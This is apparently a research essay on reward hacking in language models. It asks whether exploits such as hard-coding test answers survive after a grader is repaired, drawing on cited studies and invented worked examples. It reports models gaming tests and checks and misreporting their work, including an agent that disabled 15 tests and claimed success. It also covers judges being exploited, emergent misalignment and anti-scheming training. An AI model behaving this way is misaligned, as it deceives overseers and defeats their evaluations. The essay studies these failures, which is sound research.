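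Psychologists run a similar test on animals. *Predictive representations* (2024), a paper on how animals and machines predict future events, describes a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter makes the food less desirable, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and then watches whether it still presses the lever when pressing no longer brings food. A goal-directed rat stops, while a rat acting from habit keeps pressing. The paper reports that rats tended to be goal-directed after moderate training or on complex tasks, and habitual after extensive training.

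The experimenter withholds food during the test so that the rat can't learn anything new from it. For the same reason, researchers who tell a model about a new grader should measure its behaviour before they retrain it.

With more training, o3's behavior depended more on its beliefs about the grader, the opposite of the trend in the rats. Changing those beliefs moved the late checkpoint's rate of broken promises between 87% and 9%, but moved the early checkpoint's rate much less. The difference from the rats may be because o3 trained on many kinds of task, while a rat presses the same lever repeatedly.

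The comparison with rats is also inexact. A full stomach changes how much the rat values food, whereas a repaired grader changes which actions lead to reward. Some learners adapt to only one of these changes. *Predictive representations* discusses an agent that stores predictions about which situations will follow its current one. It adapts quickly if the rewards attached to those situations change, but not if the same actions start leading to different situations. So a model might respond to one kind of information about its grader and ignore another, and a single failure to respond wouldn't prove that all its behaviour is habit.

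Under every account, retraining with the corrected grader should reduce hard-coding, at least on the tasks that the grader scores. The accounts differ on what remains afterwards. If hard-coding is a habit, retraining weakens it where its cues occur in the new training, and elsewhere only to the extent that the change transfers. If the model seeks reward, retraining may change only its beliefs about what the grader will pass. Højmark and colleagues point out that the retraining would then carry over less well to new situations, because the model would have learned what earns reward in one setting while keeping the same underlying preferences.

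Telling a reward-seeking model about the repair before retraining it could strengthen its pursuit of reward, even as the exploit disappears. Suppose seven out of eight attempts are now honest and pass, earning a reward of 1, while the eighth earns 0. The average reward is 0.875, so each honest attempt has an advantage of +0.125. The update slightly strengthens whatever produced those attempts, including the thought that hidden tests now decide the score.

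Terminal and instrumental reward-seekers should behave differently mainly when their work is ungraded. An instrumental reward-seeker then no longer has a reason to please a grader. If a terminal one acts as though it were still in training, its behavior still depends on what developers told or taught it about the corrected reward, because it may imagine either the old grader or the new one.

Researchers could test whether a model acts from habit in ungraded work by separately varying what a request looks like and what the model believes about scoring. If the model acts from habit, its behavior should change with the request's appearance, whereas if it seeks reward, its behavior should change with its belief about scoring.

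### Two families of tasks, one repaired grader

The numbers in this example are invented. A model hard-codes its answers in 80% of tasks in two families, number conversion and date calculation. Every task comes with three visible tests, one of which is wrong. The developers fix the grader only for number conversion, where it now scores programs on a hundred hidden tests with correct answers. They leave the visible tests unchanged because correcting them would remove part of the cue that triggers the hard-coding habit.

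The experiment uses four copies of the model. The first gets no correction. The second gets a truthful notice that hidden tests now decide the score in number conversion and that scoring for date calculation hasn't changed. The third is retrained on number conversion without the notice, and the fourth gets both the notice and the retraining.

For a reward-seeker, let $w$ be the share of tasks in which it believes that hard-coding will pass. Suppose its rate of hard-coding is

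$$0.05+0.75\,w,$$

so that it is 80% when the model always expects hard-coding to pass and 5% when it never does. Suppose also that it believes the notice in 90% of tasks. In the copy that only reads the notice, $w$ falls to 0.1 for number conversion, and the rate falls to 12.5%. For date calculation, $w$ stays at 1.

Retraining without the notice brings $w$ to 0 for number conversion. The model has no information about date calculation, so suppose it suspects a repair in half of those tasks, which makes its rate on them 42.5%. If it is also given the notice, it again believes in 90% of tasks that the date grader is unrepaired. In the remaining 10% it still suspects a repair half the time, so $w$ is 0.95 and the rate is about 76%.

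The notice does not affect the habit. Retraining reduces the habit's rate in number conversion from 80% to 5%, which lowers its logit by 4.33, from 1.39 to −2.94. If a fifth of this change transfers to date calculation, the logit there falls by 0.87, to 0.52, and the rate falls to about 63%.

| Copy of the model | Reward-seeker, repaired family | Reward-seeker, unrepaired family | Habit, repaired family | Habit, unrepaired family |
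|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither told nor retrained | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Told only | 12.5% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Retrained only | 5% | 42.5% | 5% | 63% |
| Told and retrained | 5% | 76% | 5% | 63% |

Developers would most naturally judge success by whether the rate in the repaired family falls after retraining, but it falls to 5% under both accounts. The rate in the unrepaired family after silent retraining seems more informative, but it depends on guesses about transfer and suspicion. If two-fifths of the change in the habit transferred to the unrepaired family instead of one-fifth, the habit-following model's rate there would be about 41%, almost the same as the reward-seeking model's.

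The effect of the notice distinguishes the accounts much better. Before retraining, the notice reduces the reward-seeker's hard-coding by 67.5 points in the repaired family and does not change the habit. After retraining, it raises the reward-seeker's hard-coding in the unrepaired family by about 34 points. With 300 tasks for each copy, chance would usually change that difference by less than 8 points.

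The rise is especially useful evidence because it is hard to explain as obedience. A helpful model might stop hard-coding because it reads the notice about hidden tests as a request for honest work, but it is much less likely to read "the date grader hasn't changed" as a request to exploit that grader.

An intermediate result would be ambiguous. Suppose the notice reduced hard-coding in the repaired family to 46%. Half of the hard-coding might be habit and half reward-seeking, or the model might be a pure reward-seeker that believed the notice in only 45% of tasks. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure separately how often the model believed the notice.

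The table has no separate columns for terminal and instrumental reward-seeking, since both follow the grader as long as scores matter to them.

### Reflexes in everyday use

The critic who questioned the idea of metagaming also argues for habits, based on everyday use. He distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" by how a model responds to new evidence in a conversation. A model acting on reflex behaves the same way even after the reason for the behavior disappears, while one flexibly pursuing reward changes its methods to reach the same goal.

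His main example is writing style. Claude Fable 5 has verbal mannerisms that he suspects come from training with a language-model judge that simple phrases could satisfy. When a user explains that a mannerism is annoying, Fable can accurately explain why it doesn't work on this reader, even adding details of its own, but then it uses the mannerism again. He describes a similar problem with models that overstate how well their work has gone, even when users have made it clear that they dislike this.

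METR reported frequent cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, but he says he uses the model almost daily for programming and can't recall it doing anything he would call cheating. He finds it so reluctant to change existing tests that he often has to push it to delete outdated ones. He argues that the model would be nearly useless if it looked for a way to cheat whenever it received a task.

He accepts that models pursue reward flexibly in settings that look like graded episodes, such as benchmarks and hacking contests, and suggests that they can tell these settings from ordinary conversations. In one informal comparison, he had a model work in a loop against a numerical score from a judge, and it kept finding solutions that met his criteria literally but not as he intended. He then removed the score, gave the model the judge's criteria to read, and asked it to use its own judgment. The new solutions were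 much closer to what he wanted, though the original judge might have rated them slightly lower. He changed only the prompt, and he hadn't studied this systematically.

The mannerisms are weaker evidence for habit than they first appear, because a judge, not the user, assigned the reward in training. If that judge rewarded a mannerism whatever the user thought of it, a model still trying to satisfy the judge would have no reason to drop the mannerism when a user complained. The critic himself notes that a judge of user satisfaction would notice the complaint, so the real judge must be checking something less closely tied to what users feel. A better test would be to convince the model that the judge now penalizes the mannerism. If the model kept using it, habit would be the better explanation.

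His experience with programming is harder to reconcile with a model that seeks reward everywhere. But one of the metagaming study's authors replied that he gives that experience too much weight, since other users regularly see models exploit ordinary coding tasks. The author also doubts that skill at software design simply spread from automatically checked tasks to conversation, because developers probably train it directly, using models that grade against written criteria.

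Another commenter reasoned that if a grader applies many criteria and the training prompts resemble real work, a model may have difficulty predicting what will score well. The easiest way to earn reward might then be to do what a reasonable user would want. In that case, a reward-seeking model could behave well in everyday use, and its good behaviour would be little evidence of how it would act once a grader became easy to predict.

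The amount of supervision could also explain the contrast. A commenter who sees few problems when watching a model closely described leaving one alone to get a few hundred tests to pass. Hours later it reported success, but it had disabled 15 tests as impossible and hard-coded the answers to 10 others. Unlike the critic's conversations, this task had a visible target, no interruptions and probably some tests the model couldn't pass, and any of these could account for the different behavior.

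A further objection to the critic's explanation is that if models pursue reward flexibly whenever they recognise a graded episode, they should also do so when a judge scores their conversational manner, for example by writing text designed to manipulate the judge. The commenter who raised this knew of no reports that they do. That may be because their mannerisms already earn full marks, or because they lack the skill to manipulate the judge. Still, recognising a graded episode doesn't seem to be enough by itself to trigger elaborate pursuit of reward.

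The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. The critic says his claim is about which contexts lead models to pursue reward, and the study's author considers that claim much more reasonable than the essay makes it sound.

### Repairs to the reward itself

Researchers can test a corrected reward by starting a new training run with it or by continuing to train the model that learned the exploit. Only continued training can show which learned behaviors persist after the correction. Most of the published evidence instead concerns how well a better grader prevents exploits.

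*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes a successful correction. In search tasks that require only one change to the environment, the agent learned to fill that change with increasingly complex code. The code overwhelmed the language model that judged the answers, so it accepted wrong ones. The researchers added a general style check, which prevented further exploits in follow-up experiments. Both accounts predict this result, particularly if the later runs started from a model that had never learned the exploit.

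In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), the reward changed partway through a run that trained a model to edit video with software tools. The reward combined a score for the finished result with a process reward, based on a judge's score for each turn. When the process reward kept a constant weight, 44.1% of attempts were cut short, compared with 0.3% when only the result counted. Late in training, the model kept calling tools to gather evidence but often never delivered a result.

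The researchers then trained another model, reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three of the four types of task, this model averaged 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 of a model trained on results alone. On the fourth, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, while the model trained on results alone improved by 0.050. This schedule did correct the reward, but probably early in the habit's development. In the run with a constant weight, the endless gathering of evidence developed late, so the schedule may have removed the faulty incentive before the habit became strong.

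Partial repairs have worked less well. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studied training that rewards both the intended behaviour and an exploit, with a detector that catches only some forms of the exploit. Models penalised for the detected forms ended up using the undetected forms at a high rate.

A reward-seeker would move to the undetected forms deliberately, but ordinary selection among habits can produce the same shift without the model knowing about the detector. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of attempts use a detectable exploit, 10% use an undetectable one and 50% are honest, and that 60% of the honest attempts succeed. If detected exploits now earn 0, the average reward is 0.4. The undetectable exploit has an advantage of +0.6, honest work +0.2 and the detectable exploit −0.4. As in Geodesic's toy model, honest work gains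 more at first, but the undetectable exploit can take over with enough training.

A repaired reward model can also be exploited. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) collected examples of the exploits found in one training run and used them to train a new reward model, which was about as accurate on a test set as the old one. In training against the new reward model, scores on MindEval, a separate evaluation, again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of the exploits were different this time. If they had been habits left over from the earlier run, they should have been mostly the same, so the better explanation is that training found new weaknesses in the new reward model.

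There is also a theoretical guarantee for repaired rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences between pairs of behaviours to correct a reward function repeatedly. Let $\hat r_t$ be the reward after repair number $t$, and let $\pi^*_{\hat r_t}$ be the best possible policy for it. Under the paper's assumptions, if a repair no longer changes the best policy, so that

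$$\pi^*_{\hat r_t}=\pi^*_{\hat r_{t-1}},$$

then that policy does at least as well as a trusted reference policy.

The guarantee concerns the best policy for the repaired reward. A language model in training may be far from that policy, and a strong habit can keep it from getting closer. If the model hard-codes 80% of the time and makes eight attempts at each task, all eight are hard-coded in about 17% of groups (0.8⁸). Under the corrected grader, every attempt in such a group earns 0, so the model learns nothing from that group. Phi-4-mini overwrote its test function in 99.9% of attempts after Wu and Tang's training. If it kept doing so under a repaired reward, more than 99% of its groups would contain no other behaviour to strengthen. Retraining would be very slow unless developers added honest examples or a prompt that made honest attempts more common.

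A repair can also leave a small tendency to exploit graders, which grows again when another flawed one appears. Wu and Tang saw something like this within a single run, when their models mostly stopped overwriting the tests while doing so wasn't rewarded and resumed once it was. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders, describes an experiment in which six models first learned from another model's worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained an exploit. Two of the six began exploiting the tests within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and their performance on the real task collapsed. The others exploited the tests little or not at all. A residue of about 1% can therefore be enough for some models to relapse, though not all.

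Teaching a model good values doesn't replace fixing a flawed reward. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b and two variants of it on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's exploitable coding tasks. The variants had first gone through character training, one based on assigned rules and the other on values, but both still learned to exploit tests. The reward stayed flawed throughout, so the study tested whether the models would resist a bad reward and didn't measure how quickly they would recover from one.

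Several studies also compare a model that exploits a flaw with one that never had the chance to. *Steering RL Training* uses a run without any loophole as its baseline, and *Shallow Beliefs* trained control models on a patched copy of its coding tasks. These comparisons show what the flaw added, but not what repairing it would remove, because the control models never learned the exploit.

### Retraining on good behaviour

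More evidence about what survives retraining comes from supervised training, in which a model copies examples without a grader. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, where narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on programs with security flaws, and then on up to 10,000 ordinary chat responses that were helpful, harmless and honest. Afterwards they asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly.

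After the later training, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to plainly worded questions. When the prompt told it to put its answer in a Python string, a format that resembled the flawed programs it had learned from, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. That is about ten times the rate without the coding prompt, and the original model's rate was zero. The training had removed most of the misalignment, but a standard evaluation would have missed the rest.

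When good and bad examples were mixed from the start, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers much more often if the prompt resembled the bad examples, so tests with other prompts would miss most of the problem. In a mixture with 20% flawed programs, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt and less than 0.4% of the time without it. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

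These models had learned by copying, so they probably weren't behaving this way to win a grader's approval. In the worked example, a model that still hard-codes in the unrepaired family after retraining might have learned that the old grader still applies there, but it might equally have a habit that the retraining did not change. So bad behaviour that survives only in certain contexts doesn't by itself indicate reward-seeking.

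Dubiński and colleagues also found that the wording of a prompt could matter more than its meaning. They trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that fit Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This was an inoculation prompt, meant to explain unusual behaviour during training so that the model doesn't show it elsewhere. After training, most of the models nearly always claimed to be Hitler when given the instruction and almost never did without it. Some also made the claim quite often when told never to adopt unexpected characters, although a model that acted on the meaning of that instruction should have avoided it.

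The same effect could occur if developers put a notice about a repaired grader in every retraining prompt. The notice might become a cue for honest work, and the model might go back to hard-coding without it, whatever it believed about the tests. An experiment like the one in the table should therefore include prompts that omit the notice and prompts that reword it.

The effect may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own outputs. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, again with an inoculation prompt. When tested with the same prompt, it gave misaligned answers to the open questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own responses, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Prompts with similar wording but a different meaning no longer had any observed effect when the model had trained on its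 own responses. But this kind of training didn't reliably reduce the problem in every model.

Even training only on honest solutions can have mixed results. In the prompt-swapping experiment by ariana_azarbal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrote the honest solutions under a prompt that encouraged hard-coding. Training on them without that prompt raised hard-coding in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often hard-coded before training. In all four models, the rate ended higher than after training on the same solutions with the prompt left in.

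The examples contain a good deal of reasoning about tests but end in honest programs, and a commenter plausibly suggested that different models learn from different parts. A model that seldom considers hard-coding would learn mostly from the reasoning. A model that always hard-codes already reasons this way, so it would learn mostly from the honest endings. If so, a model that hard-codes in 80% of tasks would probably improve, but it might still be more inclined to think about tests than if it had trained on honest examples without that reasoning. The experiment involved no reward, so it doesn't directly test what happens when a flawed reward is corrected.

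Turner counts the result as support for his view that training strengthens the computations behind an answer. Another commenter pointed out that it supports a narrower claim. The models trained on written reasoning, which naturally became more common. It is less certain that training also strengthens the unwritten computation that produced an output, because an update favours whatever change most easily makes the output more likely, and that change could strengthen a different computation.

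The most direct evidence on reward-seeking comes from anti-scheming training, which aims to stop models from covertly acting against their developers' intentions. Højmark and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Schoen and others, this training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They see this as preliminary support for the idea that retraining may teach a reward-seeker only what earns reward in a particular setting.

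That training rewarded good behaviour rather than repairing a reward the model had already learned to exploit. A habit could also produce this pattern. If a model notices signs of a test throughout its training, its good behaviour may become tied to those signs and weaken without them, much as GPT-4o's misaligned answers depended on the coding prompt. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the signs of a test the same and change only what the model believes the grader rewards.
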